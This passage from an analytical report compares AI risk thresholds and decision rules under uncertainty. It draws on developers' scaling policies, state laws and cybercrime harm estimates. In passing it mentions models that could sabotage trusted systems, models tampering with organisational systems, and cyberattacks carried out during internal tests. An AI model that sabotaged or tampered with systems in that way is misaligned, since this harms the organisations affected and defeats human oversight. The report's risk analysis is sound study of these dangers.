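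*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), written earlier, contains a possible reply. It points out that the engineers who worried about Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and that rough, disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Suppose a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a year of using an AI system is good. Then allowing the system for a year makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million, and banning it only if the chance is higher. A regulator who refuses to give a number still has to allow or ban the system, and so acts as if the chance were below or above one in a million.

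The reply shows that regulators cannot avoid a judgement, but it doesn't make the forecasts any better. These surveys are a poor basis for a policy that would be right if the risk were 0.25 and wrong if it were 0.001. Regulators can adopt a cheap safeguard without settling the dispute if it is worthwhile at both figures. The criticism applies less to an agent's failure rate on ordinary tasks, which testers can measure at least in part.

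### What the record implies for a limit

A limit on chance alone needs a safety margin, and past errors suggest how large it might have to be. A tenfold margin would have covered the gap between the 1975 estimate and American experience, and just about covered the engineers' error on the early Shuttle flights, but it would have fallen far short of covering the managers' error. Developers who assess their own AI systems have reasons for optimism similar to those NASA's managers had, so a regulator should be slow to assume that a tenfold margin is enough.

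Under the mean rule, assessors can add an entry for the possibility that their whole analysis is wrong. Case B already has such an entry if its dangerous model represents a 1% chance that the assessment is flawed. The entry's weight should be based on the record of similar assessments, not on the assessors' confidence in their own. If 1 in 20 assessments of new systems were badly flawed, and the true failure rate in those cases averaged 1 in 1,000, this entry alone would add 0.00005 to the mean, or half the limit of 1 in 10,000.

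The Lewis review raises the most concern about the confidence rule, which depends directly on the width of the error range. If assessors think their 95th percentile is five times the median when it is really 20 times, they will approve agents whose median is four times too high. A regulator can check for this error by asking assessors for 95th percentiles on many quantities that later become known. If the true value exceeds the stated percentile in 20 cases out of 100 instead of about five, the regulator should require wider ranges.

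The worst-credible-model rule does not need those percentiles, but it fails if the model that matters is missing or experts have dismissed it. Adding "the analysis is wrong" to the list of models does not work by itself, because that model sets no upper limit on the failure rate, so no agent would pass. The regulator can include it only where a separate safeguard limits the harm whatever the agent does. The evidence for that safeguard has to be independent of the evidence for the agent, or one mistake could undermine both.

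## What current AI thresholds count

NASA's limit for crew capsules was a probability, so anyone could compare a calculated risk with it. Most AI thresholds instead describe what a model can do. They don't specify how likely harm has to be, or how sure a company has to be that the description fits its model.

### Capability without probability

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading AI companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It rates a model "High" for cyber risk if the model removes obstacles to attacks on a large scale, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably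 well-defended targets. Neither definition includes a number of attacks or a probability that one succeeds.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that a capability score is an input to a risk calculation, not its result. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out a biological attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If ten novices try each year, the model adds one attack per century on average. If 1,000 try, the same capability adds one a year.

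Google DeepMind comes closer to a limit on risk. Its September 2025 thresholds for cyber and biological risk depend on whether a model could lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The mean rule also limits expected harm, but DeepMind gives no number for "severe".

Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require companies to mitigate risks that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds specify the size of the harm but not its probability, whereas a nuclear or launch limit specifies both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that new AI safety practices are often out of line with established risk management, and the missing probability is a clear example. SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow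 its own framework, so the law's effect depends heavily on how each company treats doubt.

### Stronger safeguards in case of doubt

When tests are inconclusive, a company can wait for proof that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or it can keep safeguards in place until it has shown that the model is not dangerous. A rule that requires the second, more cautious option is called a rule-out trigger.

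In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic had to strengthen those measures if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. It released Claude Opus 4 that month with stronger protections, although it had not determined whether the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons required them. It had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

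Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these protections. They include programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which would give the company a better chance of noticing.

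The trigger resembles the worst-credible-model rule, because the company acts on the dangerous model as long as it remains credible. But the consequence is much milder, since the company still sells the AI model. If safeguards cost one unit and would prevent 1,000 units of harm from a dangerous model, they are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 1,000, so the mean rule would usually recommend them too.

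Someone still has to decide what evidence is enough to rule out a danger. Anthropic has run trials that compare how well people plan a biological attack with and without a model's help. Anterola and colleagues report that scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, both below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The trials were small, and the figures were published without margins of error. If the standard error were 0.2, there would be roughly a 44% chance that the true figure for Opus 4.5 was above 2. Comparing only the 1.97 estimate with the threshold ignores this uncertainty, as a limit on chance alone would.

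OpenAI has taken similar precautions. In 2025 it treated GPT-5 as High for biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. It did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and presented its tests as ruling out the next level, "Critical", which covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. So a developer that assigns one level as a precaution still needs to rule out the next.

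### When a company can no longer rule danger out

By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was in what it called a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic kept its safeguards, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

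The threshold for automated AI research raised the same problem. In a note that month, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

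A rule-out trigger is easy to accept while the required safeguards are practical. They might not be for the highest capability levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report's conclusion that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". A company that could neither rule out such a capability nor build the safeguards would have to stop while its competitors carried on. This is a commercial version of the objection that nothing would pass the worst-credible-model rule.

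Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was still listed as current in December (Anthropic, 2026). It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, using or stealing a model will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer still bears the burden of proof, so the recommendation still follows the logic of ruling danger out.

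However, Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do. For its most capable models, it promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument, or if all its close competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched. Otherwise, it publishes its view of the risks and explains whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and a designated officer usually make the final decision.

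The policy's thresholds also treat doubt differently. The misaligned AI threshold applies once it is "plausible" that widely trusted systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely, so a little doubt about the systems' abilities is enough to cross it. The automated AI research threshold applies only if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation. Doubt about the models' abilities can therefore keep this threshold from applying. Since July 2026, the policy has also excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress from accelerating.

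Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a sixfold safety buffer between the models the company tested and a threshold. In October 2024, the company replaced the buffer with informal estimates because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Any limit on chance alone is hard to set for the same reason.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic expresses its remaining doubt in words. It considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks it "somewhat likely" that a resulting catastrophe would be mitigated. Readers can't reliably compare these words with a numerical limit, because they may interpret them differently. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%, and both take "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, the first gets a risk of 2% and the second 0.04%, assuming a catastrophe follows whenever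 mitigation fails.

Changes in the wording are still informative. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent incidents, including cyberattacks its models carried out during internal tests.

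| Threshold | Basis | If the evidence is inconclusive | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons (2025) | Capability | Stronger safeguards apply | Worst credible model |
| OpenAI, High for biology, as applied to GPT-5 | Capability | The company treats the model as High | Worst credible model |
| Google DeepMind, cyber and biology (2025) | Expected harm, without a number | Doubt should count in the average | Mean rule |
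| Anthropic, misaligned AI (2026) | Plausible sabotage | The threshold applies if sabotage is plausible | Worst credible model |
| Anthropic, automated AI research (2026) | Ability to replace staff, or faster progress | The threshold doesn't apply yet | Limit on chance alone |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Size of harm | Depends largely on the company's framework | None |

None of these definitions specifies a level of confidence, so the confidence rule has no counterpart in the table.

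### Putting a number on misuse

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The code doesn't define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, find no consensus on what they are. Two developers could therefore treat ignorance quite differently and both believe they had followed the code.

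*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), an early proposal for numerical limits, recommends expected harm as the measure for misuse. It uses risk calculations to help set capability thresholds, but not to decide directly whether a company may release a model. This limits the damage from an unreliable estimate, although a badly placed capability threshold would still affect every model.

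Anterola and colleagues apply the idea to cybercrime. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide this total among ten types of attack. For each type,

added harm = extra attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

For attacks that trick people into giving away their passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year. AI adds 20%, or 16 million, of which 12% succeed and cost $10,000 each:

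16,000,000 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The ten types together come to $67.9 billion a year. This is for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, if the public could use it freely. As a limit, Anterola and colleagues borrow the $1 billion from SB 53. Safeguards would then have to reduce criminals' effective access to

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 1.5%

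of what they would have with public access.

| Who can use the model | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| The public | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | below $0.01 billion |

Only the last two are within the limit. Anterola and colleagues stress that most of the inputs are their own guesses, including how well each kind of release keeps criminals out. If the true exposure under vetting were a little over three times their guess, the vetted release would exceed the limit too.

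About $49.9 billion of the estimated total would remain even for a model that could not complete a single attack in a simulated corporate network, because most of the harm comes from simple crimes. By this calculation, the harm from public access to models already on sale in 2025 exceeded the limit about fiftyfold. Either the guesses are much too high or the limit is far stricter than what society has accepted. The gap is partly because the $1 billion in SB 53 refers to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones. The estimate also leaves out the use of AI for defence, but it leaves out some harm too, because it counts only extra attempts. If existing criminals also used the model and their success rate at stealing passwords rose from 10% to 12%, that alone would add another $16 billion.

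Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on a test in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on the simulated network, rather than on these dollar figures. Stronger safeguards would apply once the lower confidence bound on the model's success rate is above zero. In tests up to April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never succeeded. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber risk and added safeguards, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview.

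The confidence bound adds nothing to this trigger, because a single success proves that the success rate is above zero. Ten failures in a row don't prove that the rate is zero, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. This trigger is therefore met only if there is evidence of danger, whereas a rule-out trigger is met unless there is evidence of safety.

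For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues set the limit at progress five times as fast as usual for at least three months, without estimating harm. They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher on it than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. At the earlier rate, a 16-point gain took 357 days, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast and the model stayed below the limit. The limit is easy to check, but it counts only acceleration that has already happened.

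### Carrying experts' doubt through to the result

Anterola and colleagues give each input a single value, so their result has the form of the mean rule but includes little of the doubt that the rule is meant to average. The 2025 method they build on, by Murray and colleagues, includes more of that doubt. Experts give a low, a central and a high estimate for each input, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the harm, much as nuclear analysts do with failure rates.

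Suppose the harm is the product of three inputs, each with a lognormal distribution, and the experts are 95% confident that each is at most five times its median. Multiplying the three medians gives a single figure with no range. If the experts' errors are independent, the mean harm is 4.2 times that figure and the 95th percentile is 16 times. If one misconception makes them wrong about all three inputs in the same direction, the mean is 74 times the figure and the 95th percentile is 125 times.

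| How the errors are related | Mean ÷ product of medians | 95th percentile ÷ product of medians |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.2 | 16 |
| All in the same direction | 74 | 125 |

Touzet and colleagues argue that published estimates of AI risk tend to leave out such dependencies. One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. If an attacker's skill affects every stage of an attack, for example, the network can represent it once and connect it to all of them. Jackson and colleagues add that the network can be updated with new evidence, such as test results or incidents. But large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities.

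Murray and colleagues combine panels of human experts with language models that simulate experts. The simulated experts cost little, but they probably make many of the same errors as one another, especially if they all run on the same model, so their agreement shouldn't narrow the uncertainty range much.

A wide range around each input can still miss model uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attack on a large company succeeds in two ways. A simulated network gives 60%, while multiplying estimates for each stage of the attack gives 8.4%. They use 60%. With 8.4%, the two types of attack that depend on this estimate would add $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Drawing values from a narrow range around 60% would not reveal this difference. To capture it, the assessors would have to include both methods and give each a weight.

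Biological misuse is harder to estimate because there have been almost no sophisticated attacks to check the estimates against. Anterola and colleagues therefore only outline a future limit. Safeguards would apply if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, a model multiplied attackers' chance of success by more than a set amount, such as two. This is a confidence rule, since a model is exempt only if the assessors are 90% confident that the multiplier is below that amount.

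They add that the increase should come from the stages that now stop most attackers, such as obtaining, preparing and releasing the agent. An attack needs every stage to succeed, so raising the chance of success in planning from 90% to 99% would multiply the overall chance by only 1.1. Nobody has published the stage-by-stage estimates needed for this limit.

### One threshold under four rules

The cyber limit shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a company wants to release a model like Mythos Preview to vetted users, and the regulator allows it to add at most $1 billion a year to the average damage from cybercrime. The assessors give 97% weight to a model in which vetting works as planned and the added harm is $0.32 billion. They give 3% to one in which it fails badly, and criminals have as much access as the public would have with safety filters. The added harm is then $39.3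 billion, and the mean is

0.97 × 0.32 + 0.03 × 39.3 = $1.49 billion

| Rule | The threshold in words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on chance alone | The best model predicts at most $1 billion a year | $0.32 billion: pass |
| Mean rule | The average over all models is at most $1 billion a year | $1.49 billion: fail |
| Confidence rule | The assessors are 95% confident that the harm is at most $1 billion a year | $0.32 billion: pass |
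| Worst-credible-model rule | Every credible model predicts at most $1 billion a year | $39.3 billion: fail |

To apply a limit on chance alone, the regulator needs good estimates of how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do. Insurers, police forces and security companies hold much of this information. The developer would supply its record of how well vetting works, and the regulator would have to trust that the record is typical.

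Applying the mean rule also requires an estimate of the probability that the vetting fails. The release passes only if this is below about 1.7%, so an expert panel would have to distinguish 1% from 3%, which few could do from judgement alone. A record of how often similar safeguards have failed at all AI companies would help, and mandatory incident reports could provide one. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such failure, in which the filters were missing from exchanges with contractors for 11 months. Anthropic later downgraded its February verdict.

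For the confidence rule, independent auditors could test the vetting by posing as criminals who apply for access. If none of 199 applicants got in, the auditors could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such applicants would get in. But real criminals can try again, and someone with a 1.5% chance each time has a 14% chance of getting in within ten attempts. They can also steal a legitimate user's account. The auditors would have to test these routes too. Anterola and colleagues point out that no existing body has the power to demand such audits for a limit shared by all companies. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with the limit.

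The worst-credible-model rule doesn't require an estimate of the probability that the vetting fails, but someone has to decide which failures are credible. Theft of the weights probably counts as credible, and Anterola and colleagues' estimate for downloadable weights suggests that it could add over $100 billion a year. The company would have to show that no credible attacker could steal the weights. It could hire skilled testers to try, but they may not match the best state hackers. Governments know more about what those hackers can do, and would have to share some of that knowledge with the regulator.
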